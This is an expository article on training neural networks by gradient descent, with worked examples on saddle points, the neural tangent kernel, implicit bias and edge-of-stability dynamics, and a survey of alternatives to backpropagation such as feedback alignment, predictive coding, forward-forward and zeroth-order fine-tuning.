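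$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v + \epsilon}.$$

Typical values are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.999 for $\beta_2$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero. The average $m$ works like momentum. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ removes the scale of the derivative, so a weight whose derivative is always 0.5 and one whose derivative is always 0.0005 take steps of the same size. If a derivative keeps switching sign, $m$ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

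Adam therefore helps when some layers have much smaller gradients than others, but it can't recover information that the backward pass has lost. In a recurrent network, the derivative for a weight is a sum over time steps. If the contribution from 100 steps ago is a millionth the size of the latest one, Adam scales both up or down together, and the old contribution still has almost no effect on the update. Adam also wasn't necessary for training very deep networks. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their residual networks with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, much as Rumelhart's group had done in 1985.

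AdamW, a common variant of Adam, separates weight decay from the rest of the update so that Adam's rescaling doesn't affect it. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a single table instead of adjusting each one independently. The momentum for such a table is often strong in a few directions and weak in the others, and Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them. In 2025 Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion weights. In a smaller trial run, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens had grown out of control, so Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the weights that produce these scores whenever the scores get too large.

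## Why does gradient descent not get stuck in bad solutions?

Better starting weights, normalisation and residual connections kept the gradient usable in deep networks. But gradient descent can still end in a local minimum, where the loss may be far above the lowest the network could reach.

Minsky and Papert pressed this objection in 1988, when they reissued *Perceptrons*. They complained that many researchers mistook backpropagation for a new kind of learning, when it is "merely a particular way to compute a gradient" and the learning itself is hill-climbing. They wrote that everybody in the early years of cybernetics knew that hill-climbing works on easy problems but almost always becomes impractical on large ones. The perceptron rule finds a solution whenever one exists, while gradient descent with hidden units can miss it. On this view, the successes of 1985 and 1986 prove little, because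 those problems were tiny and the difficulty grows with size.

### Paths around a barrier

Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged in *Nature* that gradient descent might end in a poor local minimum. They reported that this happened very rarely, and only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Each extra connection adds a dimension to the space of possible weights, and they thought these dimensions provide paths around the barriers that create poor local minima.

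An invented loss shows how this can work. With a single weight $u$, let

$$E(u) = (u^2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}(u + 1)^2.$$

The best value is $u = -1$, where the loss is 0. There is a second minimum at $u = 0.95$, with a loss of 0.39, and a barrier between the two where the loss rises to 1.1. Gradient descent that starts at $u = 1.5$ and takes small steps ends in the poor minimum. Now add a second weight:

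$$E(u, v) = (u^2 + v^2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}(u + 1)^2.$$

The barrier is still there along $v = 0$, but the low ground now forms a ring around it. At the old poor minimum, the loss still rises if $u$ changes, but it falls if $v$ changes in either direction. Starting from any small nonzero $v$, gradient descent follows the ring downhill to $u = -1$.

### Saddle points

The second weight turned the poor minimum into a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argues that poor minima are rare in large networks and that saddle points are the main obstacle.

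A point of zero gradient is a minimum only if the loss curves up in every direction. If each of $N$ directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, all of them would curve up with probability $2^{-N}$. That is about one in a thousand for 10 directions and one in $10^{30}$ for 100. Physicists who study random functions have found a more precise result. The higher the loss at a point of zero gradient, the larger the share of directions that lead down, so nearly all true minima of these functions have a loss close to the lowest possible.

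A network's loss isn't a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the theory of random functions applies to it. They searched for points of zero gradient in the loss of a small network, using shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. As predicted, points with higher loss had more downward directions, although the curvatures didn't follow the theoretical distribution exactly. These results support the idea, but they are weak evidence about large networks because the network tested was small.

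For networks without activation functions there is a proof. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that a network with one linear hidden layer has saddle points but no poor minima. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. If the input and the target are both 1, the output is $w_1w_2$ and the loss is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2.$$

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives a perfect answer. The only other point with zero gradient is $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. From there, moving both weights in the same direction lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it.

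Saddle points still slow training. Dauphin and colleagues illustrate this with the surface $5x^2 - y^2$. With a step size of 0.05, each step halves $x$ and multiplies $y$ by 1.1, so $y$ takes about 73 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1. If the downward curvature were a hundred times weaker, the same growth would take almost 7,000 steps. The loss would hardly change for most of that time, so training would appear to have reached a minimum.

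Networks have such plateaus where several hidden units compute nearly the same thing. Rosenblatt's identical hidden units, which a fixed rule could never separate, are the extreme case. If the units differ slightly, gradient descent gradually enlarges the difference until they compute different things. Dauphin and colleagues proposed speeding this up by dividing the gradient in each direction by the size of the curvature, which produces larger steps in flatter directions. They report better results than standard methods gave on some deep and recurrent networks, but measuring curvature takes extra computation.

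### Proofs for very wide networks

From 2018 on, mathematicians proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if a network is wide enough. The proofs look at the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let $f_a$ be the output for training example $a$, and $t_a$ its target. With squared error and very small steps, the outputs change over training time $\tau$ according to

$$\frac{df_a}{d\tau} = -\sum_b K_{ab}\,(f_b - t_b), \qquad K_{ab} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f_a}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f_b}{\partial w_i}.$$

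The number $K_{ab}$ measures how much a correction for example $b$ also changes the output for example $a$. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named the table of these numbers the neural tangent kernel. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive number $\lambda$, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda\tau}$, and training can't stop until every error is zero. In the two-weight network, the table is the single number $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is zero only at the saddle point.

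$K$ depends on the weights, so it could shrink during training, but making the network wide prevents this. Suppose a network has $m$ hidden units and scales each one's contribution to the output by $1/\sqrt m$. Changing every output weight by about $1/\sqrt m$ in the right direction then changes the output by about $m \times 1/\sqrt m \times 1/\sqrt m = 1$. With 10,000 units each weight has to move by only 0.01, and with a million units by 0.001. Because the weights hardly change, $K$ hardly changes either.

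These theorems don't cover networks of realistic size. In an early proof by Simon Du and colleagues, for a single hidden layer, the required width grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples, which is about $10^{28}$ for 50,000 examples. Later proofs require much less width. But large language models usually train on more tokens than they have weights, and their loss never gets near zero, so a guarantee of a perfect fit has little relevance to them.

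A constant $K$ also leaves out the learning of representations, which made backpropagation interesting in 1986. If the derivatives never change, the network is a weighted sum of fixed features, much like Rosenblatt's perceptron with its random middle layer. Its hidden units can't come to represent nationality or generation, as they did in the family-tree network. The theory explains well how a network with far more weights than it needs can fit its training data, but it doesn't explain well how the network learns representations.

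### Fitting random labels

The best evidence about larger networks comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random classes. They then trained several networks on these labels without changing any settings. The table gives accuracy without weight decay or altered copies of the images. Guessing would get 10% right.

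| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

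Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the correct labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and the loss began to fall sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of thing. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

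This is a much stronger reply to Minsky and Papert than the one from 1986. Random labels contain no pattern that could guide the search, yet gradient descent found weights that fit nearly all of them. The existence of such weights was not surprising, since Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with two layers of rectified units and $2n + d$ weights can represent any labels for $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For 50,000 images of about 3,000 numbers each, that is only about 103,000 weights.

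But a low training loss is not the same as good answers on new data, and here the experiment made things harder to explain. According to classical theory, a model does well on new data if it is too limited to fit noise. One way to measure this, Rademacher complexity, assigns +1 or −1 to the examples at random and asks how closely the best available model can match:

$$\hat R = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

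If $\hat R$ is near 0, test error must be close to training error. For networks that can fit random labels, $\hat R$ is close to 1, which guarantees nothing about test error. The VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way, gives no useful guarantee for the same reason.

Another classical approach, uniform stability, limits how much one training example can affect the trained model. Its definition doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same whether they are true or random. But in the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

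The experiment also shows that regularisation, meaning deliberate limits such as weight decay, can't be the main explanation. The small Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or randomly cropped images, and 89.05% with both. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with its regularisation switched on, although AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that a learning method can generalise well even though the class of models it chooses from isn't simple.

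### Implicit bias

If many sets of weights fit the training data, performance on new data depends on which one training reaches. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions even though nothing in the loss favours them. A short proof identifies this bias for linear models.

Suppose a unit with two weights and no activation function is trained on a single example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit the example perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient is the error times the inputs, so every step moves the weights parallel to (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can therefore only end at (1, 2), which is the solution with the smallest weights. Its squared length is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

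The same holds with more weights and more examples, provided that the steps are small enough for training to converge. Starting from zero, the weights are always a combination of the training inputs. Let $w^*$ be the solution of this form. Any other solution is $w^* + z$, where $z$ has no effect on any training output and is therefore at right angles to every input, and so to $w^*$. By Pythagoras,

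$$\lVert w^* + z\rVert^2 = \lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \lVert z\rVert^2,$$

so every other solution is longer.

The bias comes from the update rule as much as from the loss. In the example, the derivative for $w_2$ is always twice the derivative for $w_1$. Adam removes this difference in scale and moves both weights equally, so it ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the training example, but they predict differently on new ones. For inputs 1 and 0, the gradient descent solution gives 1 and the Adam solution gives 1.67.

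Zhang and colleagues point out that small weights don't explain why some architectures generalise better than others. In their experiment, the small Inception network and the network with three hidden layers had similar numbers of weights and both fitted the true labels perfectly, but Inception got 86% of the test images right and the other network got 52%. Much of the useful bias must come from Inception's convolutional design. Nobody has found a rule for deep networks in general that is as simple as the one for linear models.

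### Steps that should be too large

The step size $\eta$ also affects where training ends. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}Sw^2$, where $S$ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta S$. If $S$ is less than $2/\eta$, $w$ shrinks toward the minimum; if $S$ is greater, $w$ jumps from side to side by ever larger amounts. With $\eta = 0.5$, the limit is 4. A curvature of 3 gives a factor of −0.5, and a curvature of 5 gives −1.5. In a network, the limit applies to the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness. Classical theory guarantees a falling loss only if the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

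In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that networks train successfully without this guarantee when every step uses the whole training set. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), the sharpness usually dips briefly, then rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near that value as training continues. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that they found it with various architectures, datasets and losses.

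The two-weight network shows why such training need not blow up. At a minimum, its sharpness is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so minima with very unequal weights are the sharpest. If $r = w_1w_2 - 1$ is the error, one step of gradient descent changes the inequality between the weights to

$$(1 - \eta^2r^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2).$$

With tiny steps, the factor is almost 1, so the weights stay about as unequal as they were at the start. With large steps, every sizeable error makes the weights more equal. The table shows a run that starts at (2.2, 0.5) with a step size of 0.5. Its last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that tiny steps would reach from that point.

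| Step | Output (target 1) | Loss | Sharpness of that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.112 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.441 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1.52 | 0.133 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 0.008 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 1.03 | 0.0004 | 2.9 |

The first minimum is too sharp for the step size, so the output swings from side to side and the loss grows almost a hundredfold. The swings move the weights toward flatter minima and die out once the sharpness is below 4. But the network computes the same function at all these minima, so a flatter one is not necessarily better on new data.

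In real networks, the sharpness also rises during training. In an account called self-stabilisation, ordinary descent raises the sharpness until it passes $2/\eta$, and growing oscillations then bring it back down. *Edge Flow* (2026) turns this account into a continuous-time equation that reproduces the oscillations and the spikes in the loss, with only small discrepancies.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* explains why the limit remains $2/\eta$ even when the loss isn't a simple bowl, by comparing each step with the next. In one dimension, each step equals the previous one multiplied by $1 - \eta\bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the average curvature between the points where the two steps start. The steps therefore alternate in direction and grow whenever $\bar S$ exceeds $2/\eta$.

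It is less clear why the sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the rise for granted. It finds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle and the effective step size allows the rise. The rise is also a problem for the theory of very wide networks. With squared error, $K$ determines the sharpness near a perfect fit, so a constant $K$ would keep the sharpness nearly constant too.

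Most training uses a small batch of examples per step, and each batch has its own loss with its own curvature. The sharpness of the loss over the whole training set can therefore be a misleading guide to stability. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* instead measures curvature batch by batch, along the direction of the update.

### Where gradient descent does fail

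Very small networks do get stuck. Suppose a network has one rectified unit with a single weight $w$ and must output 1 for the input 1. If $w$ starts at −1, the output and the slope are both zero, so the weight never changes. If the network adds up ten such units with random starting weights, it gets stuck only if all ten start negative, which happens about once in a thousand tries. The failures at addition in 1985 fit this pattern, since adding a third hidden unit stopped them.

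Parity is a more serious failure, because a larger network doesn't fix it. Minsky said in an interview that, as far as he knew, the new networks didn't work on parity. Small cases do work, including the four-input network of 1985. But suppose there are $n$ inputs, each on or off at random, and the target $t$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of active inputs in some unknown subset is odd. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative for a weight is

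$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \langle f\,g\rangle - \langle t\,g\rangle, \qquad g = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w},$$

where $f$ is the network's output and the brackets mean an average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the subset. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. It follows that the squares of $\langle t\,g\rangle$ for all $2^n$ possible subsets add up to just $\langle g^2\rangle$, and the average square is $\langle g^2\rangle/2^n$.

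With 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer is typically about 33,000 times smaller than $g$, so distinguishing it from sampling noise takes about a billion examples. The obstacle is a nearly flat plateau rather than a bad valley. The calculation applies to a differentiable network of any size.

The task itself is not hard. A network with 30 hidden units can represent the solution by counting, as the four-input network did. A different method can find the subset from just over 30 examples by treating them as linear equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

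Gradient descent works better on images and text than on the parity task because partial progress usually lowers the loss. A network that detects only the top stroke of a 7 can guess digits better than chance, but in the parity task, a network that has found 29 of the 30 relevant inputs still does no better than guessing.

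## Can deep networks be trained without backpropagation?

Researchers have looked for alternatives to backpropagation since the 1980s, partly to explain how brains learn and partly to save memory and time. Several alternatives work on small tasks. For language models, two kinds of method had come close to backpropagation by late 2026. One cuts the backward pass into shorter pieces, and the other adjusts a model already trained with backpropagation.

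### Objections from biology and engineering

Rumelhart and colleagues called their procedure implausible as a model of the brain without giving reasons, but others soon gave some, among them Stephen Grossberg and Francis Crick. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, consider two objections especially serious. The first is the weight transport problem. The recursion for hidden units reuses the forward weights, but neurons conduct in only one direction, so a brain would need separate return connections with exactly the same weights. Nobody knows what would keep the two sets equal. The second objection is that error signals travel back through a network without changing its activity, unlike any known feedback in the brain.

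Engineers have different complaints about backpropagation. It causes delays, because a layer can't change its weights until error signals have come back through all the later layers. It also uses a lot of memory. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) estimate that training OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion weights, takes about 600 gigabytes of memory with the Adam optimizer, compared with about 60 to run it.

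### Random return connections

Feedback alignment solves the weight transport problem by giving up on equal weights. It replaces the forward weights in the recursion with fixed random numbers $b_{jk}$:

$$\delta_j = f'(s_j)\sum_k b_{jk}\,\delta_k.$$

A small example shows how feedback alignment can work even when the return weight starts with the wrong sign. Take a network with one linear hidden unit, an input of 1 and a target of 1. Its weights start at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = -0.5$, so its output, $w_1w_2$, is 0. Because $w_2$ is negative, backpropagation would lower $w_1$. Feedback alignment with a return weight of 1 raises it instead, and the output moves away from the target. But the update for $w_2$ doesn't use the return weight, and once $w_1$ is positive, that update raises $w_2$. With very small steps, the output falls to −0.19 and then recovers. As $w_1$ passes 1, $w_2$ becomes positive,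 matching the sign of the return weight. Training ends at about $w_1 = 1.52$ and $w_2 = 0.66$, with an output of 1. The method is named for this alignment of the forward weight with the return weight.

Direct feedback alignment goes further by sending the output error straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own random weights, so the layers can be updated at the same time.

### Learned inverses

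Target propagation gives each hidden layer a target, as LeCun's virtual targets did, but it finds the targets with a second set of weights. These weights learn an approximate inverse $g$, which reconstructs a layer's activity $h$ from the activity $z$ of the layer above. If $t_z$ is the target for the upper layer, the obvious target for the lower one is $g(t_z)$. Difference target propagation corrects this for errors in the inverse:

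$$t_h = h + g(t_z) - g(z).$$

Suppose the upper layer doubles its input, so that $h = 3$ gives $z = 6$, and the target is 8. The lower layer should then output 4. If the learned inverse is $g(z) = 0.5z + 0.4$, the simple rule gives 4.4, while the corrected rule gives $3 + 4.4 - 3.4 = 4$. The downward pass does not need the forward weights, and its signals describe activities rather than errors. However, the original version of the corrected rule still used a gradient to set the target for the last hidden layer.

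Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton, tried these methods on ImageNet. They used a network without shared weights, because a brain has no obvious way to keep the weights of distant connections identical. They searched for a design that suited target propagation, then tuned each method separately on the same network. All training started from random weights.

| Method | Wrong first guess | Right class not in top five |
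|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71.43% | 49.07% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.08% | 82.54% |
| Difference target propagation | 98.34% | 94.56% |
| The same, with no gradient for the last hidden layer | 99.28% | 97.15% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.93% | 40.17% |

Target propagation's error rate was close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing, so it had learned almost nothing. Some variants had come close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which shows that results on small tests can be misleading. One likely problem is that a class label contains too little information to reconstruct suitable activity in earlier layers for a particular photograph. On CIFAR-10, adding 512 output units that carried more information about the image helped considerably.

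Later work has narrowed the gap on ImageNet. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that the correct feedback to a hidden layer depends on the layer's current activity, but a random feedback matrix stays fixed. They attach a small network to the hidden layer, train it to predict the label from that layer's activity, and pass the output error back through it. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after training from scratch. All methods used the same settings except for the learning rate.

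| Network | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | With small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 (convolutional) | 69.22% | 44.20% | 61.28% |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 73.58% | 0.72% | 66.27% |

These networks still used some backpropagation. Lin and colleagues divided each one into three modules, and gradients passed through the layers inside each module. When they divided ResNet-32 into 16 modules, the new method reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.98% for backpropagation.

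### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, every layer predicts the activity of the next. During training, the output units hold their target values, and the hidden units adjust their activity until the prediction errors are as small as possible overall. Only then do the weights change. For one linear hidden unit with activity $h$, input $x$ and target $t$, the quantity to minimise is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - w_1x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - w_2h)^2.$$

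Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

$$h - w_1x = w_2\,(t - w_2h).$$

The hidden unit's prediction error equals the output's error times the weight between them, as in backpropagation. If $x$, $w_1$ and $t$ are 1 and $w_2$ is 0.5, a forward pass gives $h = 1$ and an output error of 0.5, so backpropagation assigns the hidden unit an error of 0.25. With predictive coding, $h$ settles at 1.2, which leaves an output error of 0.4 and a hidden error of 0.2. Each weight then changes according to the activity at one end and the error at the other.

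This answers the objection about separate error signals, since the errors now change the network's activity. But the equation still uses $w_2$ in both directions, so the basic version doesn't solve the weight transport problem. Settling also takes many rounds of calculation for each example. After training, the network needs only a single forward pass, like any other.

For a long time, predictive coding failed in networks with many layers. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained residual networks with up to 128 layers, but only on simple classification tasks. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) still lists training very deep networks on ImageNet as an unsolved challenge, and training language models as a more distant one. Predictive coding has done better as a model of the brain. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) reports that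 networks with local learning based on predictive coding develop rich, brain-like representations, but acknowledges that nothing ensures a weight change at one level will benefit the others.

### Forward-forward

Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It uses two forward passes and no backward pass across layers. One pass uses positive data, such as a digit with its correct label, and the other uses negative data, such as the same digit with a wrong label. Each layer has its own loss, which depends on its "goodness" $G$, usually the sum of its squared activities. With $f$ as the sigmoid and $\theta$ as a threshold, the loss is

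$$E = -\ln f(G^+ - \theta) - \ln f(\theta - G^-).$$

Training therefore makes the layer more active for positive data and less active for negative data. Suppose a layer with two units has activities 1 and 2 for a positive example, and the threshold is 4. Its goodness is 1² + 2² = 5, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two activities are −0.54 and −1.08. These are in the same ratio as the activities, so the correction strengthens the existing pattern and contains no information about which activities would be useful to later layers.

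In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) use this to explain why forward-forward does worse than backpropagation. If two images produce nearly the same activity in a layer, the layer gets nearly the same correction for both, even when later layers need to tell them apart. The layers also change at the same time, so each has to learn from shifting inputs. Their theory relies on strong assumptions, but they also tested the effect of locality directly. They divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks, kept the forward-forward loss, and let gradients pass within each block but not between blocks.

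| Blocks | Layers per block | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% |
| Backpropagation on the usual loss | | 85.7% |

Accuracy improved each time gradients could travel further through the network. Letting them pass through the whole network closed about 26 of the 33 points between the first and last rows, which leaves about 7 attributable to the unusual loss.

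Wu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on text, using the same number of tokens for every method at a given model size. They tried both forward-forward and giving each layer its own next-word loss. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Weights | Backpropagation | Next-word loss at each layer | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
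| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Both alternatives fell further behind as the models grew. At the largest size, forward-forward's perplexity was nine times that of backpropagation.

### Shorter backward passes

Local learning works much better when each piece of the network has many layers. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) split transformers into two or four blocks. Each block except the last has a temporary extra network that predicts upcoming tokens, and no gradient passes between blocks. They trained models of about 125 million and 400 million weights from scratch, on as many tokens as ordinary models of the same size. With two blocks, their best design's loss was only 0.017 higher than backpropagation's for the smaller model and 0.027 higher for the larger one. With four blocks, the differences were 0.074 and 0.062. The larger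 model's loss with backpropagation was 2.418.

The comparison leaves out the computation needed for the extra networks. In the larger model with four blocks, they added 48% to the training computation, though each block needed only about half as much memory for activations. Each block after the first predicted barely better than the block below it. Each block learned to predict the next token by itself, and its training did little to make its features useful to later blocks.

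*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets some information from the top reach the lower modules. A language model ends with a large table of weights that turns its final activity into a score for every token. Other local methods learn a separate table for each module. In SOLO, all modules use a copy of the final module's table from the previous training step, so they learn to express their predictions in the same form. Yin and colleagues trained models from scratch on 15 billion tokens and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text.

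| Weights | Backpropagation | Two modules | Four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

SOLO's average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and reasoning stayed within one percentage point of backpropagation's. With two modules, it needed 11 to 13% more computation. Because each module could release its activations early, SOLO processed up to 1.44 times as many tokens per second as backpropagation when the work passed through a chain of chips. When the chips divided the examples among themselves instead, SOLO was slower than backpropagation at two of the three sizes with two modules, and at all three with four.

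These are the strongest results for local learning on language models, but the models were not fully trained by current standards. The largest was trained on 7.5 tokens per weight, while Moon and colleagues used 20. SOLO still relies on backpropagation. The models have 24 layers, so with two modules each gradient passes back through 12 of them, plus the temporary network. Yin and colleagues didn't try eight modules, because the temporary networks would have increased computation by 89% at the smallest size.

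### One random direction among $n$ weights

Zeroth-order methods have no error signals at all. They only evaluate the loss. The simplest one picks a random direction $u$ in the space of all weights, moves the weights a little way along it and then a little way in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{E(w + \varepsilon u) - E(w - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\,u.$$

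This takes two forward passes, far fewer than finite differences need. But it measures the slope in only one direction, which is almost certainly a poor one.

To see how poor, let $u$ have length 1 and turn the axes so that the first one points along the gradient. The cosine of the angle between $u$ and the gradient is then the first component, $u_1$. The squares of all $n$ components add up to 1, and a random direction favours no axis, so

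$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The squared cosine also determines how much progress a step can make. Suppose the loss has gradient $g$ and the same curvature $S$ in every direction. A step of length $a$ along a direction with cosine $c$ changes the loss by $-ac\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}Sa^2$. The best step lowers it by

$$\frac{c^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{2S}.$$

The squared cosine $c^2$ between a step and the gradient is 1 when the step follows the gradient and averages $1/n$ when its direction is random, where $n$ is the number of weights. A network with a billion weights would therefore need about a billion random steps to match one step of gradient descent. Averaging the estimates from $N$ random directions raises $c^2$ to about $N/n$, but takes $N$ times as many evaluations.

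Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, measured the cosine in a language model with about 350 million weights and found that it was typically about 0.00004, as the theory predicts. They then trained the model from scratch with each method for the same number of steps. The loss fell below 3.0 with AdamW and backpropagation, but got stuck near 8.5 with the zeroth-order method, not far below the 10.8 a model would get by giving every token the same probability.

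Their own proposal keeps the gradient from backpropagation and uses random directions only to estimate curvature. This estimate can be much less accurate than the gradient and still help. With this method, a model with 770 million weights took 3.9 hours to reach the loss that AdamW reached in 7.5 hours and 20,000 steps. The method normally adds 1,024 forward passes per step and needs idle machines to run them.

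### Why fine-tuning works all the same

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* that two forward passes per step can be enough to fine-tune even models with billions of weights. Their method, MeZO, saves memory by storing only the seed of the random number generator and recreating the direction $u$ from it when needed.

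Their explanation is that progress depends on how many directions the loss curves in, not on the number of weights. Suppose the loss has curvature $S$ in $r$ directions, which include the gradient's, and is flat in all the others. If $u$ consists of $n$ standard normal random numbers, a step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on average by

$$-\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2S(r+2)\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

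The best step size lowers the loss by $\lVert g\rVert^2/\bigl(2S(r+2)\bigr)$, which is $1/(r+2)$ of what gradient descent achieves and no longer depends on the number of weights. Nearly all of the random step is still useless, but it is in flat directions where it does no harm, so the steps can be much larger. If $r$ is 100, training takes about 100 times as many steps as gradient descent, rather than billions of times as many.

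Malladi and colleagues argue that pretraining creates roughly this situation. MeZO also needed a prompt that phrased the task as text to complete, so that the task resembled the next-word prediction the model had already been trained to do. A model with random weights lacks this advantage.

With OPT-13B, MeZO came within one percentage point of fine-tuning by backpropagation, or did better, on 7 of 11 tasks. On the other four, it was 3 to 14 points behind. These results use the best of three versions of MeZO for each task. MeZO used a twelfth of the memory but took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for backpropagation. Each step was faster, however, and for a 30-billion-weight model MeZO needed half as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

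Results are worse when there is little data. *AdaMeZO* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model with 350 million weights, on 16 examples per class. Average accuracy was 73.0% with backpropagation and 64.8% with MeZO. Newer versions are more efficient. *FZOO* (2025) scored 3 points higher than MeZO on average with a third of the forward passes, and Chaubard and colleagues got better results by testing many directions per step and taking far fewer steps.

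### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies test a whole population of random changes $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights. Each changed model attempts the task and receives a reward $R_i$. After rescaling the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the method moves the weights toward the changes that did well:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

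In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to pretrained language models with up to 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30. In the task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as $100 \times (6 + 3) + 50 = 950$. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation.

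| Pretrained model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

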